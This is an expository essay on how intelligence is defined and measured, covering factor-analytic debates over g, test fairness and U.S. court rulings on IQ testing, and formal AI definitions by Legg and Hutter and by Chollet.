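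In this model, called mutualism, abilities also support one another as a child develops. A larger vocabulary makes it easier to follow an argument, for instance, and following arguments is a good way to pick up words. Each ability grows until it settles at a level

x<sub>i</sub> = K<sub>i</sub> + Σ M<sub>ij</sub> x<sub>j</sub>,

where K<sub>i</sub> is the limit that the ability's own resources would set, and M<sub>ij</sub> is the strength of the help it gets from ability j. Van der Maas and colleagues simulated 1,000 people with 16 abilities each. They drew every person's 16 limits independently, around an average of 3, and set all the M<sub>ij</sub> to 0.05. Someone with average limits throughout reaches 12 on each ability, because 3 + 15 × 0.05 × 12 = 12. Someone whose limit is one unit higher for memory alone ends up about 1.14 units higher in memory and 0.19 units higher in each of the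 other 15 abilities.

With these small spillovers, the simulated scores correlated at about 0.5 and a single factor fitted them well, although the model contained no general ability. When the researchers removed the spillovers, the correlations fell to around zero.

Unlike the rival accounts, mutualism makes a prediction about growth that researchers can check by testing the same people twice. *Mutualistic Coupling Between Vocabulary and Reasoning Supports Cognitive Development During Late Adolescence* (Kievit, Lindenberger and colleagues, 2017) reports a study that tested 785 people aged 14 to 24 on vocabulary and visual puzzles, and retested 566 of them about a year and a half later. People with larger vocabularies at the start improved more on the puzzles, and people who were better at the puzzles gained more vocabulary. A mutualism model fitted these changes much better than a model in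 which g drives both abilities. But the study covered only two tests and two occasions, and the paper cites earlier work on children aged two and a half to ten that fitted g theory better.

Kovacs and Conway (2019) offer another explanation, process-overlap theory, which also doesn't assume a general ability. They conclude that an IQ score is an index of specific abilities. Thomson made a similar suggestion in 1950, when he compared factors to a cost-of-living index. Such an index is useful and can be accurate, but it doesn't cause the prices it summarizes.

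### One factor or several

Researchers who agree on the correlations can still describe them with different abilities. Louis Thurstone, an American psychologist, explained why in *The Vectors of Mind* (1934), a presidential address to the American Psychological Association. He pictured each test as a point on a ball, with closely correlated tests near each other. Describing where the points are requires axes, like the lines of latitude and longitude on a globe. The correlations fix the distances between the points, but the researcher is free to turn the axes, which is called rotation.

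Two factors are needed to describe the four invented tests in the next table. The first pair of columns uses a general factor and a second factor that contrasts verbal with spatial tests. The other pair uses a verbal factor and a spatial factor.

| Test | General | Verbal versus spatial | Verbal | Spatial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary | 0.76 | 0.32 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Reading | 0.68 | 0.26 | 0.7 | 0.2 |
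| Block puzzles | 0.64 | −0.52 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Mazes | 0.58 | −0.44 | 0.2 | 0.7 |

To get the correlation between two tests, one multiplies their loadings on each factor and adds the products. For vocabulary and reading, the first description gives 0.76 × 0.68 + 0.32 × 0.26 = 0.60, and the second gives 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.60. The two descriptions also agree about every other pair, so no further data on these correlations could show that one is right and the other wrong, though a psychologist may find one easier to interpret.

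Rotating the axes does not change which tests cluster together. When Thurstone reanalysed nine real tests, he found the verbal ones in one group and the practical ones, such as mazes, in another. He thought psychologists should define mental abilities by such clusters, but he also noticed that the clusters correlate. If the axes in the example run through the middle of each cluster instead of meeting at right angles, the verbal and spatial factors correlate at about 0.5. A factor analysis of these factors can then recover a general factor at a higher level.

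In a 1993 book, John Carroll reconciled Spearman's view with Thurstone's by reanalysing more than 460 sets of test data and arranging abilities in three levels. Narrow abilities such as memory span are at the bottom, broad abilities are above them, and g is at the top. Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC) theory combines this hierarchy with earlier work by Raymond Cattell and John Horn, who distinguished fluid intelligence (reasoning about new problems) from crystallized intelligence (knowledge and skills acquired from one's culture). Other broad abilities in CHC theory include short-term memory, visual processing and speed.

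*Introduction to the Special Section on Cognitive Abilities* (2004), which marked the centenary of Spearman's paper, reports wide agreement on some hierarchy of this kind. The top of the hierarchy is more disputed. Carroll accepted g, whereas Horn thought the broad abilities were too different for a general factor to mean much. Psychologists can use the CHC list of broad abilities whether they side with Carroll or Horn.

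### Gould's criticism and the replies

The best-known attack on g comes from the palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould, in his 1981 book *The Mismeasure of Man*. According to Wikipedia's *The Mismeasure of Man* (2007), the book criticizes the belief that one can assign worth to people and groups by measuring intelligence as "a single quantity". Gould stressed that if g is prominent with the axes in one position and disappears when they are rotated to another, and both positions fit the data equally well, then the analysis cannot show that g is a thing in the head. He accused Spearman and his followers of reification, or mistaking an abstraction for a thing. He returned to the subject in *Curveball* (1994), his New Yorker review of *The Bell Curve*, a book about intelligence and social class in the United States.

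Carroll replied in a 1995 retrospective review of Gould's book. Quillette's *The Mismeasurements of Stephen Jay Gould* (2019), an essay hostile to Gould, reports that Carroll thought Gould had misunderstood what factor analysis is for and how to interpret it. Jensen had already complained in 1982 that Gould attacked positions no intelligence researcher held. Carroll's own hierarchy is a good reply on rotation. Thurstone's axes spread the general factor over several abilities, but the positive correlations that gave rise to it reappear as correlations between those abilities.

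The charge of reification is harder to assess. Scientists often infer things that they cannot observe, and sometimes they are right. Tredoux, citing Carroll, does not see what is wrong with reification, and adds that if it is wrong, Thomson did it thousands of times with his bonds. But Gould was right that a factor analysis alone doesn't establish a single cause. The models of Thomson and of van der Maas and colleagues show this better than rotation does, because they specify other causes that would produce the same correlations. *Unsocial Intelligence* (Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart, 2024) makes the same objection to general factors in the scores of AI models. It also describes a more modest use of "g", as shorthand for the fact that the scores correlate.

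Another worry is that each set of tests, or battery, might have its own g. Thurstone pointed out in 1934 that researchers can assemble several batteries that each fit a single factor, but that a mixture of tests from all of them may need more than one. He considered the choice of which original factor to call general "statistically arbitrary". Deary has also acknowledged this long-standing worry.

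The evidence since then is mostly reassuring. In 2004 Wendy Johnson, Thomas Bouchard and colleagues analysed the results of 436 adults who had taken three different batteries, and the g factors from the three batteries correlated at 0.99 or higher. In 2008 Johnson, Bouchard and Jan te Nijenhuis repeated the analysis with five batteries and 500 Dutch seamen. The correlations were at least 0.95, except those involving a battery of just four similar puzzle tests, which fell as low as 0.77.

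So the choice of tests hardly matters as long as the battery is varied, which is strong evidence against the idea that g is an accident of which tests one psychologist chose. (These correlations are between the factors, corrected for measurement error, and a person's actual scores on two batteries would agree less closely.) However, the result doesn't favour Spearman over Thomson. If each varied battery samples many processes from the same pool, all of them will give nearly the same estimate of how well those processes work overall.

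### What is found and what is chosen

The positive correlations are an empirical finding and don't follow from any definition of intelligence. Vocabulary and puzzle scores might have correlated negatively, for instance, if time spent on words came at the expense of puzzles.

Studies have also found that g predicts later outcomes. Kievit and colleagues list health, income, mortality and educational attainment among them. The relation is very strong for school results. Deary and colleagues followed more than 70,000 English children and reported in 2007 that g at age 11 correlated at 0.81 with overall achievement in national examinations at 16. The correlation with job performance is less certain. Frank Schmidt and John Hunter put it at 0.51 in 1998, but Paul Sackett and colleagues lowered it to 0.31 in 2022, largely because they thought earlier researchers had corrected too much for employers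 not hiring everyone who applies. This dispute is about statistics and doesn't depend on how much anyone values job performance.

Psychologists choose the tasks in a test battery. Thurstone described how they do this when he set out the best evidence for a general factor. They list all sorts of feats that, by common sense, people must be "smart, clever, intelligent" to do well, and find that nearly all of them correlate positively. The everyday meaning of "intelligent" therefore helps to select the tasks before anyone computes a correlation, and Spearman's rankings for brightness and common sense relied on it too. Because different batteries agree, choosing other tasks of this kind would probably make little difference, though adding the islanders' navigation still might.

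Rotation is also a choice, but it makes little difference for many purposes. Anyone who uses all the factors to predict examination results will make the same predictions after rotating them. The choice matters more when someone keeps only one factor. In the example with vocabulary and mazes, an employer who ranks applicants only on the general factor may hire a different person from one who ranks them only on the spatial factor.

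Finally, someone has to name the factor. Thurstone reported that his wife, the psychologist Thelma Thurstone, gave about 380 students questionnaires on subjects such as the church, divorce, birth control and communism, and found a conspicuous common factor. The Thurstones called it radicalism, but he admitted that one could also see it as a matter of religion, and the correlations were compatible with both names. The name "intelligence" for g has a good deal of support. Gignac and Szodorai (2024), in *Defining intelligence*, mention a survey in which two dozen experts gave two dozen definitions, but they also find common ground. Fifty-two professors signed a definition that includes reasoning, planning, solving problems and learning quickly. Tests that load highly on g do seem to demand much of this, though hardly any IQ test requires people to plan anything that takes longer than a few minutes.

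### Why this factor should get the compliment

If neuroscientists discovered a single property of the brain that accounted for g, they would vindicate Spearman and explain why people who do well in classics also tend to have common sense and do well at puzzles. But the discovery wouldn't show why this property deserves more praise than others.

A high g loading clearly doesn't make an ability admirable. Spearman thought that few abilities involved his common function more than telling two nearly identical tones apart. He may have overestimated this, but either way his paper gave readers no reason to start admiring piano tuners for their minds. The islanders could also go on valuing the navigator's memory for stars even if it turned out to have a low loading.

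A defender of g can reply that it is valuable because it is broad. An ability that helps with almost everything is worth having whatever one's aims are, so calling it intelligence doesn't favour the school board's priorities over the islanders', and I.Q. researchers needn't decide which skills matter most. This seems to be the best argument for applying a word of praise like "intelligence" to g, and it works well if g is a cause. But if Thomson or van der Maas and colleagues are right, g is only a summary, and the particular processes or abilities behind it are what help people with their aims. The argument also assumes that usefulness for many purposes deserves praise, which is itself a value judgment, although one that most people would share.

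Predictive success doesn't remove the need for such a judgment either. Jensen held that mental tests are valid if they improve predictions of how well people do in a "larger, more important sphere of activity". Statistics can show that g predicts examination results better than it predicts how much someone does for their neighbours. But because Jensen's standard depends on which activities are "important", whoever judges the test must still decide how much each prediction should count.

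## Fairness and validity in intelligence testing

Alfred Binet and Théodore Simon decided what an intelligence test should find out before they built one. In *New Methods for the Diagnosis of the Intellectual Level of Subnormals*, Binet (1905) wrote that the purpose was to learn whether a child was "normal or retarded". He ranked judgment, or good sense, above the other intellectual faculties because of its importance "for practical life" (reprinted in New Learning Online's *Binet's Intelligence Test*). On this view, a sensible child who forgets things is more intelligent than a child with an excellent memory and little sense. This ranking is a value judgment, and Binet's reason for it suits a school deciding which children to help, though perhaps not a university choosing mathematicians.

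Lewis Terman of Stanford University published an expanded American version, the Stanford-Binet, in 1916. Cave notes that Binet had not designed his test to rank people finely, but Terman used it that way. Terman also took the scores to show a fixed inborn capacity and hoped that testing would reduce the number of children born to low scorers. Binet had protested against the "brutal pessimism" of treating a score as unchangeable, according to the history of testing in *Larry P. v. Riles* (1979), a ruling by the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. Evidence that a test identifies struggling children doesn't show that they cannot improve, so Terman's use of the test needed separate evidence.

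### Which group differences a test may show

Test builders try out more questions than they keep. For their 1937 revision of the Stanford-Binet, Terman and his colleague Maud Merrill dropped the questions on which boys and girls differed most. Witnesses in *Larry P.* testified that testers had changed an earlier version because they assumed that a difference in scores between the sexes was unacceptable. The witnesses also said that no testing company had ever tried to do the same for racial groups.

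Suppose a trial set contains 20 questions that boys answer better, 20 that girls answer better and 20 that show no difference. A builder who keeps all the boys' questions and only five of the girls' will find that boys are more intelligent, and the opposite selection will favour girls. Keeping equal numbers makes the averages roughly equal, but this equality is then a design requirement and not evidence about boys and girls. The requirement may still be sensible, since the builder cannot independently know which selection is right.

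The same method would not work for race, because questions can balance one another only if some favour each group. In *Parents in Action on Special Ed. (PASE) v. Hannon* (1980), from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Illinois, Judge John Grady wrote that the few researchers who had looked agreed that black children scored lower on average on every question. Dropping questions could shrink such a gap but not remove it.

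The size of the racial gap in IQ scores depends on the kinds of questions in the test. A study of 2,000 black and 2,000 white children, which the California court considered, found a gap of about 12 IQ points in vocabulary but only two in a number-coding task. A test with more coding and less vocabulary would therefore show a smaller gap, but it would probably predict school results less well, because schoolwork requires a lot of vocabulary. And if the gap reflects poor schooling, a test that hides the gap may make it harder to demand better schools. Testers could therefore have had good reasons to treat sex and race differently, but on the court's account they mostly assumed that the sex difference was an error in the test and that the racial difference was a fact about the children.

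Norms involve a similar choice. They are the scores of a sample of people, which testers use to convert correct answers into an IQ. An IQ of 100 is by definition the average for a person's age, and 15 points are one standard deviation, a measure of how widely scores spread. David Wechsler, who developed another widely used test, based his norms on white people only and wrote in 1944 that they could not be used for black Americans. In the 1970s publishers added black children to their samples in proportion to the population. The judge in *Larry P.*, Robert Peckham, objected that the questions had barely changed. Adding people to a sample changes how many correct answers earn an IQ of 100, but it does little to narrow or widen the gap between groups. On the revised Wechsler test for children, white children aged about six to ten averaged 103 and black children 88.

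### Two definitions of a fair test

A gap in scores between groups does not settle whether a test is unfair, because the groups may differ in what the test is supposed to predict. In 1968 the psychologist T. Anne Cleary defined a test as biased against a group if its members consistently do better than their scores predict. In 1971 Robert Thorndike proposed instead that a cutoff score is fair if it admits people from each group in proportion to the number who would succeed.

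These definitions can conflict. For example, a college might have 100 applicants from each of two groups. In both groups, 80% of high scorers and 40% of low scorers would succeed if admitted.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| High scorers | 70 | 30 |
| High scorers who would succeed | 56 | 24 |
| Low scorers who would succeed | 12 | 28 |
| All who would succeed | 68 | 52 |

If the college admits the high scorers, the test is fair by Cleary's definition, because applicants with the same score have the same chance of success in either group. The pass line is unfair by Thorndike's definition, because group A gets 70 places for 68 people who would succeed, while group B gets 30 places for 52. An applicant who would succeed has an 82% chance of admission in group A (56 out of 68) and a 46% chance in group B (24 out of 52).

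The two definitions conflict because no actual test predicts success perfectly. If every high scorer and no low scorer would succeed, each group would have as many high scorers as people who would succeed, and both definitions would be satisfied. A more accurate test would therefore reduce the disagreement.

To meet Thorndike's definition, a college with 100 places would have to give about 57 to group A and 43 to group B, including 13 of group B's low scorers. It could then expect about 75 successful students instead of 80, and 13 high scorers from group A would lose their places to people with half their chance of success. People who accept every number in the table can still disagree about which definition is better. Someone who thinks that places should go to the applicants with the best prospects will prefer Cleary's. Thorndike's will appeal more to someone who thinks that capable people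 shouldn't suffer more from a test's mistakes because of their group.

Defenders of standardised tests usually rely on Cleary's definition, and by that standard their evidence is rather strong. Cleary compared the grades of black and white students at three American colleges. At two of them she found no significant difference in how scores predicted grades, and at the third the scores predicted higher grades for black students than they earned. Later research on American college admissions and employment has mostly agreed that tests do not underestimate how well black applicants will do. Defenders can add that scores predict a good deal for people in general, including the examination results and job performance already discussed.

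This evidence is only as good as the outcome that the tests predict. If teachers mark down the same dialect that lowers a child's vocabulary score, scores and grades will agree and the test will look unbiased. Whether a test counts as biased can also depend on which outcome is chosen, and Blili-Hamelin and Hancox-Li point out that this choice depends on what people value. A medical school might want to predict marks in anatomy, or whether its graduates will work in towns that are short of doctors. The same entrance test could be fair by Cleary's definition for one outcome and biased for the other. Researchers could publish the results for both, as with the error counts for the driving test, and let the school choose.

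### Two judges and the same kind of test

American courts had to decide what counts as unfair when black parents challenged the use of IQ tests to place children in special classes. In California, black children were 10% of pupils but about 25% of those in classes for the "educable mentally retarded", the official term at the time. The state's IQ cutoff was two standard deviations below average. About 2% of all children scored below it, compared with about 15% of black children.

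Peckham ruled for the children in 1979. He found that the tests were culturally biased and that nobody had validated them for placing children more or less permanently in what he called dead-end classes. One Wechsler question asked what a child should do if a much smaller child started a fight. The correct answer was not to hit back. Black six- and seven-year-olds missed the question more than twice as often as white children, a difference Peckham attributed to culture.

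Grady heard a similar case in Chicago, where black children were 62% of pupils and 82% of those in the special classes. The two children named in the suit had each spent years in such classes before a new assessment found that they had normal intelligence and treatable learning disabilities. Grady did not trust either side's experts enough to rely on them, so he went through the two Wechsler tests and the Stanford-Binet question by question. He found nine questions biased or suspicious enough that schools should not use them. One asked what a stomach does, and a psychologist testified that many black children answer "It growls" because they often go hungry.

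But Grady ruled for the schools in 1980. He considered the chance that these questions would put a child in the wrong class "practically nonexistent". Missing one question rarely ended a section of the Wechsler tests, and psychologists looked at evidence besides the score.

The judges agreed on a surprising amount. Neither thought the tests measured inborn ability. Both accepted that black children scored about 15 points lower on average than white children, and both considered a wrong placement very harmful. Both also noticed that nobody had systematically compared how black and white children answered each question. Peckham held this lack of evidence against the schools, which had not shown that the tests were suitable, while Grady held it against the parents, who had not shown where the bias was. When evidence is missing, a court can decide the case by choosing who has to supply it, and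 that choice depends partly on which mistake the court more wants to avoid.

Neither judge had a good method for finding biased questions. Grady could spot a question that required unusual knowledge, but a question that looks fair may still be harder for one group. Peckham's comparison of the fight question is weak evidence, since a group that misses more questions overall will probably miss this one more often too. A better method would compare black and white children with the same total score. If the black children still miss the question more often, something other than the ability the test measures is probably affecting their answers. Even this comparison cannot detect a bias that lowers black children's scores equally on every question.

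Peckham's demand for validation seems to address the schools' main defence more directly. Both states' laws described the classes as making children "economically useful and socially adjusted". The Chicago schools argued that scores indicate how well a child is likely to do in school. That is a reason to expect low scorers to struggle in an ordinary class, but it doesn't show that they would do better in a special one.

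Cleary's definition offers little protection here. Suppose schools used the invented test in the table for placement and sent all low scorers to special classes. They would misplace 12 of the 68 children in group A who could succeed in an ordinary class, or 18%, and 28 of the 52 in group B, or 54%. The scores would still predict equally well in both groups. (Thorndike, whose definition would condemn this result, was the first expert to testify for the state in *Larry P.*)

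In 1986, an appeals court upheld part of Peckham's decision and reversed part, according to the California Department of Education. That year, Peckham extended his ban on IQ tests to nearly all black children referred for special education. A group of black parents sued over the wider ban in 1988, and he lifted it in 1992, Education Week (1992) reported. Peckham had made the rule to protect black children, but it also treated them differently from everyone else.

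### Whether consequences belong to validity

Peckham faulted the tests for the classes that children were placed in because of their scores. Psychologists disagree about whether such consequences are relevant to a test's validity.

Samuel Messick, a psychologist at ETS, argued in 1989 that validity covers both the conclusions people draw from test scores and the actions they take based on them, so anyone who validates a test must examine the social consequences of using it. In his view, a bad consequence makes a test less valid only if it results from a flaw in the measurement, such as questions that depend on something other than the intended ability. The test is at fault if a hungry child loses points for saying that stomachs growl and ends up in the wrong class, but the school is at fault if it neglects weak readers whom the test correctly identified.

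Denny Borsboom, Gideon Mellenbergh and Jaap van Heerden defended a much narrower definition of validity in 2004. They argued that a test is valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and differences in it cause differences in the scores. A thermometer is valid because temperature moves the mercury. If a general uses it to choose the coldest night for an attack, moral objections to the attack don't affect the thermometer's validity.

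The dispute is partly about the meaning of "validity", since both sides can agree that a school should not use a test in a harmful way. Borsboom and colleagues have the clearer vocabulary, because they can say that a test measures reading accurately and that a school should stop using it without seeming to contradict themselves. Their definition also keeps value judgments out of validity, as defenders of neutral measurement want.

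Under a causal definition of validity, IQ tests are valid measures of general intelligence only if a general ability causes people's scores, and they may not meet that standard. If g is only a summary, as in Thomson's model, the tests would not be valid in this sense, however well they predicted examination results. Anyone who defends the tests by their predictions needs a looser definition of validity, and then has to say which predictions matter.

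A test's consequences can also distort the evidence about it. Blili-Hamelin and Hancox-Li, following Anderson, describe how IQ can become a self-fulfilling prophecy. If a school gives low scorers fewer resources, they will learn less, and their later results will seem to confirm their earlier scores. Borsboom and colleagues could reply that this is simply bad evidence, which researchers can correct by comparing children with similar scores whom schools placed in different classes. That seems right, but researchers would notice the problem only if they studied what schools do with the scores.

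### Five scores and a death sentence

In 2002 the U.S. Supreme Court ruled in Atkins v. Virginia that states may not execute people with intellectual disabilities, but largely left the definition to the states. Alabama requires prisoners to prove that they have an IQ of 70 or below and serious difficulties in everyday functioning, and that both began before age 18. In 2014 the Court added that states must allow for the margin of error in an IQ score.

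Joseph Clifton Smith, whom Alabama sentenced to death for a 1997 murder, scored 75, 74, 72, 78 and 74 on five IQ tests. The U.S. Supreme Court agreed in *Hamm v. Smith* (2026) to decide how courts may consider several scores together. It heard arguments in December 2025 but dismissed the case on 21 May 2026 without deciding. The dismissal leaves in place a lower court's finding that Smith is intellectually disabled, so Alabama cannot execute him. The New Republic infers from the separate opinions that the vote was 5–4. The Congressional Research Service (2026) describes the question about multiple scores as unresolved, and Petrie-Flom Center's *Intellectual disability geography and a life or death decision* (2026) explains that the dismissal leaves that question to the states.

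The lawyers and justices discussed several ways of using the scores.

| Method | Smith's result |
|---|---|
| Highest score | 78 |
| Average | 74.6 |
| Median (the middle score) | 74 |
| Lowest score | 72 |
| Lowest score minus its standard error of 3 | 69 |

Another method is a composite score, which treats the five tests as one long test. No expert in the case calculated one. It comes out lower than the average, because scoring about 25 points below 100 on five different tests is rarer than doing so on one. Smith's scores are 127 points below 100 in total. If r is the correlation between any two of the tests, the composite is

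100 − 127 / √(5 + 20r).

If the tests have a correlation of, say, 0.9, this gives 73.5. If each test has a standard error of 3, the usual 95% range for the composite is about 70.7 to 76.3, entirely above the cutoff of 70. With a correlation of, say, 0.8, the composite is 72.3 and the range is about 69.4 to 75.2, which includes the cutoff. So lawyers who agreed to use a composite could still disagree about the result until someone established how closely the tests correlate.

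Justice Samuel Alito, who dissented, would let courts use any reasonably sound method, including the composite, the median and an expert's judgment of where the scores cluster. He strongly objected to relying on the lower end of the lowest score, as an appeals court had done earlier in the case. He argued convincingly that under that rule, someone who had scored 100 five times, in the 90s five times, in the 80s once and 71 once could still meet the IQ requirement. Alito also thought higher scores are usually more informative, since anxiety, lack of sleep and poor effort lower a score.

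Justice Sonia Sotomayor, who supported the dismissal, cited the opposite concern from an association of disability specialists, that when several scores are all far below 100, a person's true score may be lower than any of them. She added that all three experts at Smith's hearing had considered the scores together with other evidence, such as his school record and how he coped with daily life, instead of combining them with a formula. Alito replied that without clear rules about IQ, whether a prisoner lives or dies will depend on which expert a judge believes.

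Better statistics could settle some of these questions, such as how closely the tests correlate and how often poor effort lowers a score, but not how sure a court should be before it spares someone. Alabama requires the prisoner to show that disability is more likely than not, a probability above 50%. By the same expected-harm reasoning used for special schooling, this threshold is right if wrongly executing a disabled person is exactly as bad as wrongly sparing someone who is not disabled. If the wrongful execution is nine times as bad, the threshold falls to 10%.

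The Court soon declined another case of this kind, an appeal by Victor Saldaño, a prisoner in Texas, in June 2026 (Totenberg, 2026, *Supreme Court declines to hear Texas man's intellectual disability case in capital case*). He is now likely to be executed, although experts for both the defence and the state had concluded that the law did not allow it.

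## Intelligence defined as reaching goals or learning efficiently

An IQ score compares a person with others of the same age, so it is a poor measure of a machine that calculates faster than any person but can't tie a shoelace. Several computer scientists have looked for a definition of intelligence that applies to any system, whether or not people value what it does. A successful definition would be a good counterexample to the claim that measuring intelligence requires a value judgment.

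### Universal intelligence

In *Universal Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2007) collected definitions from psychologists and AI researchers and condensed them into the idea that intelligence is the ability "to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". They define an agent as anything that takes in information and acts, and an environment as whatever responds to its actions, such as a maze or a card game.

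After each action, the environment gives the agent a number called the reward, and the agent tries to collect as much reward as it can. The reward replaces an explanation of the goal, which a dog or a simple program wouldn't understand. In one of Legg and Hutter's examples, the agent guesses how many of two tossed coins will land heads, and earns a dollar for each correct guess. If the coins are fair, the best plan is to guess one head every time. If they are heavily biased, a good agent eventually notices and changes its guess.

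Universal intelligence is the agent's expected reward in every environment, weighted and added up:

Υ(π) = Σ<sub>μ∈E</sub> 2<sup>−K(μ)</sup> V<sub>μ</sub><sup>π</sup>

Here π is the agent and Υ(π) is its score. E is the set of all environments that a computer program can describe, and μ is any one of them. V<sub>μ</sub><sup>π</sup> is the agent's expected total reward in μ, which is at most 1. K(μ) is the complexity of μ, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it on an agreed computer, called the reference machine. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity because a short program can print it, while a long random string usually requires a long one.

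The weight 2<sup>−K(μ)</sup> halves with every additional bit, so simple environments count most. Some unequal weighting is unavoidable, because there are infinitely many environments. Legg and Hutter based theirs on Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. IQ tests also rely on this principle. The correct continuation of 2, 4, 6, 8 is 10, although a more complicated formula produces the same four numbers followed by 58.

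The definition gives sensible results in simple cases. IBM's Deep Blue, which beat the world chess champion in 1997, gets a very low score because it can only play chess. A crude program that remembers which actions have led to rewards scores higher. Nobody can calculate exact scores, because no general method finds the shortest program for every environment, but researchers can estimate them by testing agents on a sample of environments. Legg and Hutter described the measure as objective and in no way centred on humans.

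### Choices inside the formula

Rewards come from outside the agent, so whoever describes an environment decides what counts as success in it. Legg and Hutter don't have to favour any particular goal, because E contains environments that reward curing simulated patients and others that reward poisoning them, but they do have to compare rewards that arrive at different times. Suppose one agent quickly finds a way to earn 0.9 in every round. Another explores for 80 rounds, earning 0.2 on average, and then earns 1 in every round. After 100 rounds the first agent has 90 points and the second has 36, but after 1,000 rounds the second is ahead by 936 to 900. Legg and Hutter grant that which agent is better depends on how much one values early rewards. They avoid setting a general discount rate by capping the total reward in each environment, but the preference between early and late rewards is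 then built into the environments.

The choice of reference machine has attracted more criticism. A program's length depends on the language it is written in. A maze takes very few bits to describe in a language with a built-in command for mazes, and the same is true of card games in a language designed for them. In a toy case with only two environments, changing the language can reverse the ranking of agents.

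| Agent | Reward in the maze | Reward in the card game | Score if the maze takes 2 bits and the card game 5 | Score if the maze takes 5 bits and the card game 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.231 | 0.078 |
| Y | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.100 | 0.209 |

With the first machine, the maze has a weight of 1/4 and the card game 1/32, so X scores 0.9 × 1/4 + 0.2 × 1/32 = 0.231. Using the other machine swaps the weights, so Y ranks first, although neither agent has changed.

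A theorem limits how much the choice of machine can change a string's complexity. Any general-purpose computer can run a translator for the programs of any other, so switching machines never adds more than the length of the translator. Ten extra bits are negligible for a string with a complexity of a million bits. But universal intelligence uses complexity as an exponent, so ten bits change a weight by a factor of about 1,000. Legg and Hutter acknowledged that a different machine can change which of two agents ranks higher, but they expected the effect to be small for highly intelligent agents as long as the machine is simple.

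In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, Leike and Hutter (2015) showed how large the effect can be. They examined AIXI, a theoretical agent that Hutter had designed and that earns the highest possible score when it uses the same reference machine as the test. They imagined an environment in which AIXI's first action leads to a reward of 0 forever, while any other first action leads to the maximum reward forever. If the machine is chosen so that this environment receives 99.9% of the weight, AIXI scores at most 0.001, and every agent that starts with a different action scores at least 0.999. They also proved that for any agent that a computer can run, even one that does nothing, there is a machine that brings its score as close to the maximum as one likes. They concluded that the measure is "entirely subjective". *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) had already pointed out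 that, with some choices of machine, a single environment can almost completely determine an agent's score.

The obvious reply is that nobody would use such a machine, and Leike and Hutter themselves call their machines unnatural. Shane Legg and Joel Veness tried a simple one in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011), testing agents on randomly generated programs. The test gave sensible results, and minor changes to the machine made no important difference. This is encouraging, but they tried only one basic machine and described it as a single data point. Much of the criticism would be answered by evidence that very different reference machines agree as closely as the g factors from varied test batteries do.

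It is harder to say in general what makes a machine natural. Markus Müller tried to identify the best machines by how easily other machines can simulate them, but the mathematics turned out to have no solution. Another idea is to accept only machines with a short translator to some trusted machine, but then someone has to choose the trusted one. This rule also might not exclude a machine rigged in favour of doing nothing, because doing nothing is very easy to describe.

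If researchers did agree on a machine, the weights might involve no view about what is good for anyone, because simplicity is an epistemic value. But the weights would also make the score rather irrelevant to most things people do. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) notes that almost all environments have a complexity above 100 bits, yet those at or below 100 bits determine the score almost entirely. In ordinary computer text, 100 bits is about 12 characters. Running a hospital surely takes more than that to describe, so skill at it would barely affect the score. Legg and Hutter wondered whether people might score lower than some learning programs, and thought that finding out would require experiments.

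### Chollet's efficiency of learning

The AI researcher François Chollet objects to measuring intelligence by success at all, because enough practice or built-in knowledge can produce success without it. One example in Chollet's paper, *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), is OpenAI Five, a program that beat top players at the video game Dota 2 after training on 45,000 years of play. It could handle only 16 of the game's more than 100 characters, and within days of its public release players who were not champions found reliable ways to beat it. Chollet defines intelligence instead as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills, given what it knew at the start and what it has experienced. In the version of the formula that asks whether a system becomes good enough at each task, its intelligence is

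I = Avg<sub>T∈scope</sub> [ ω<sub>T</sub> · θ<sub>T</sub> · Σ<sub>C</sub> P<sub>C</sub> · GD / (P + E) ]

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| T | A task in the scope, which is the set of tasks under consideration |
| ω<sub>T</sub> | The value of becoming good enough at the task |
| θ<sub>T</sub> | The level of skill that counts as good enough |
| C and P<sub>C</sub> | A course of training that gets the system to that level, and the probability of that course |
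| GD | Generalisation difficulty: how far a solution must go beyond what was enough in training |
| P | Priors: how much of the solution the system already had at the start |
| E | Experience: how much new and relevant information it received in training |

The last three are fractions of the length of the shortest program that solves the task. Suppose the generalisation difficulty is 0.6 and two learners both start with priors of 0.2. If one needs experience of 0.4 to reach the required level, the last part of the formula is 0.6 / (0.2 + 0.4) = 1. If the other needs experience of 1.0, it is 0.6 / (0.2 + 1.0) = 0.5, although both end up equally skilled. A learner who reaches the required level in only half of the possible courses also loses credit, because the probabilities add up to a half.

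These lengths also depend on a reference machine, but this seems less serious than in Legg and Hutter's formula because Chollet divides one length by another instead of using length as an exponent. If the shortest solution has 1,000 bits, a ten-bit change shifts the fraction by about 0.01.

The value of a task, ω<sub>T</sub>, matters more. Two learners might differ in how efficiently they learn to solve paper puzzles and to sail. For simplicity, the required skill θ<sub>T</sub> is 1 for both tasks.

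| Learner | Efficiency at puzzles | Efficiency at sailing | Score if both tasks have value 1 | Score if sailing has value 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1.25 |
| B | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.70 | 1.50 |

A school board that values the tasks equally would call A more intelligent, but islanders who depend on voyages would choose B. Chollet openly describes the values as a "subjective frame of reference" and the required level of skill as a subjective threshold. For a human-like form of intelligence, he gives high values to tasks that matter to people and no value to tasks unrelated to human life.

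Chollet has an argument for this human-centred scope. According to a result called the No Free Lunch theorem, any two methods of solving problems do equally well when one averages over every possible problem. A method can be better only for some range of problems, so anyone who measures intelligence has to choose a range. People are specialised as well. They are good at finding a short route through a handful of points on a map, but when researchers ask for the longest route instead, they do worse than a very simple rule of thumb. Chollet concludes that measuring all systems on one absolute scale, as Legg and Hutter want to do, is a mistake. (They could reply that they don't average over all problems equally, since they favour simple ones. The theorem shows that some such preference is necessary, but not that it has to be a human one.)

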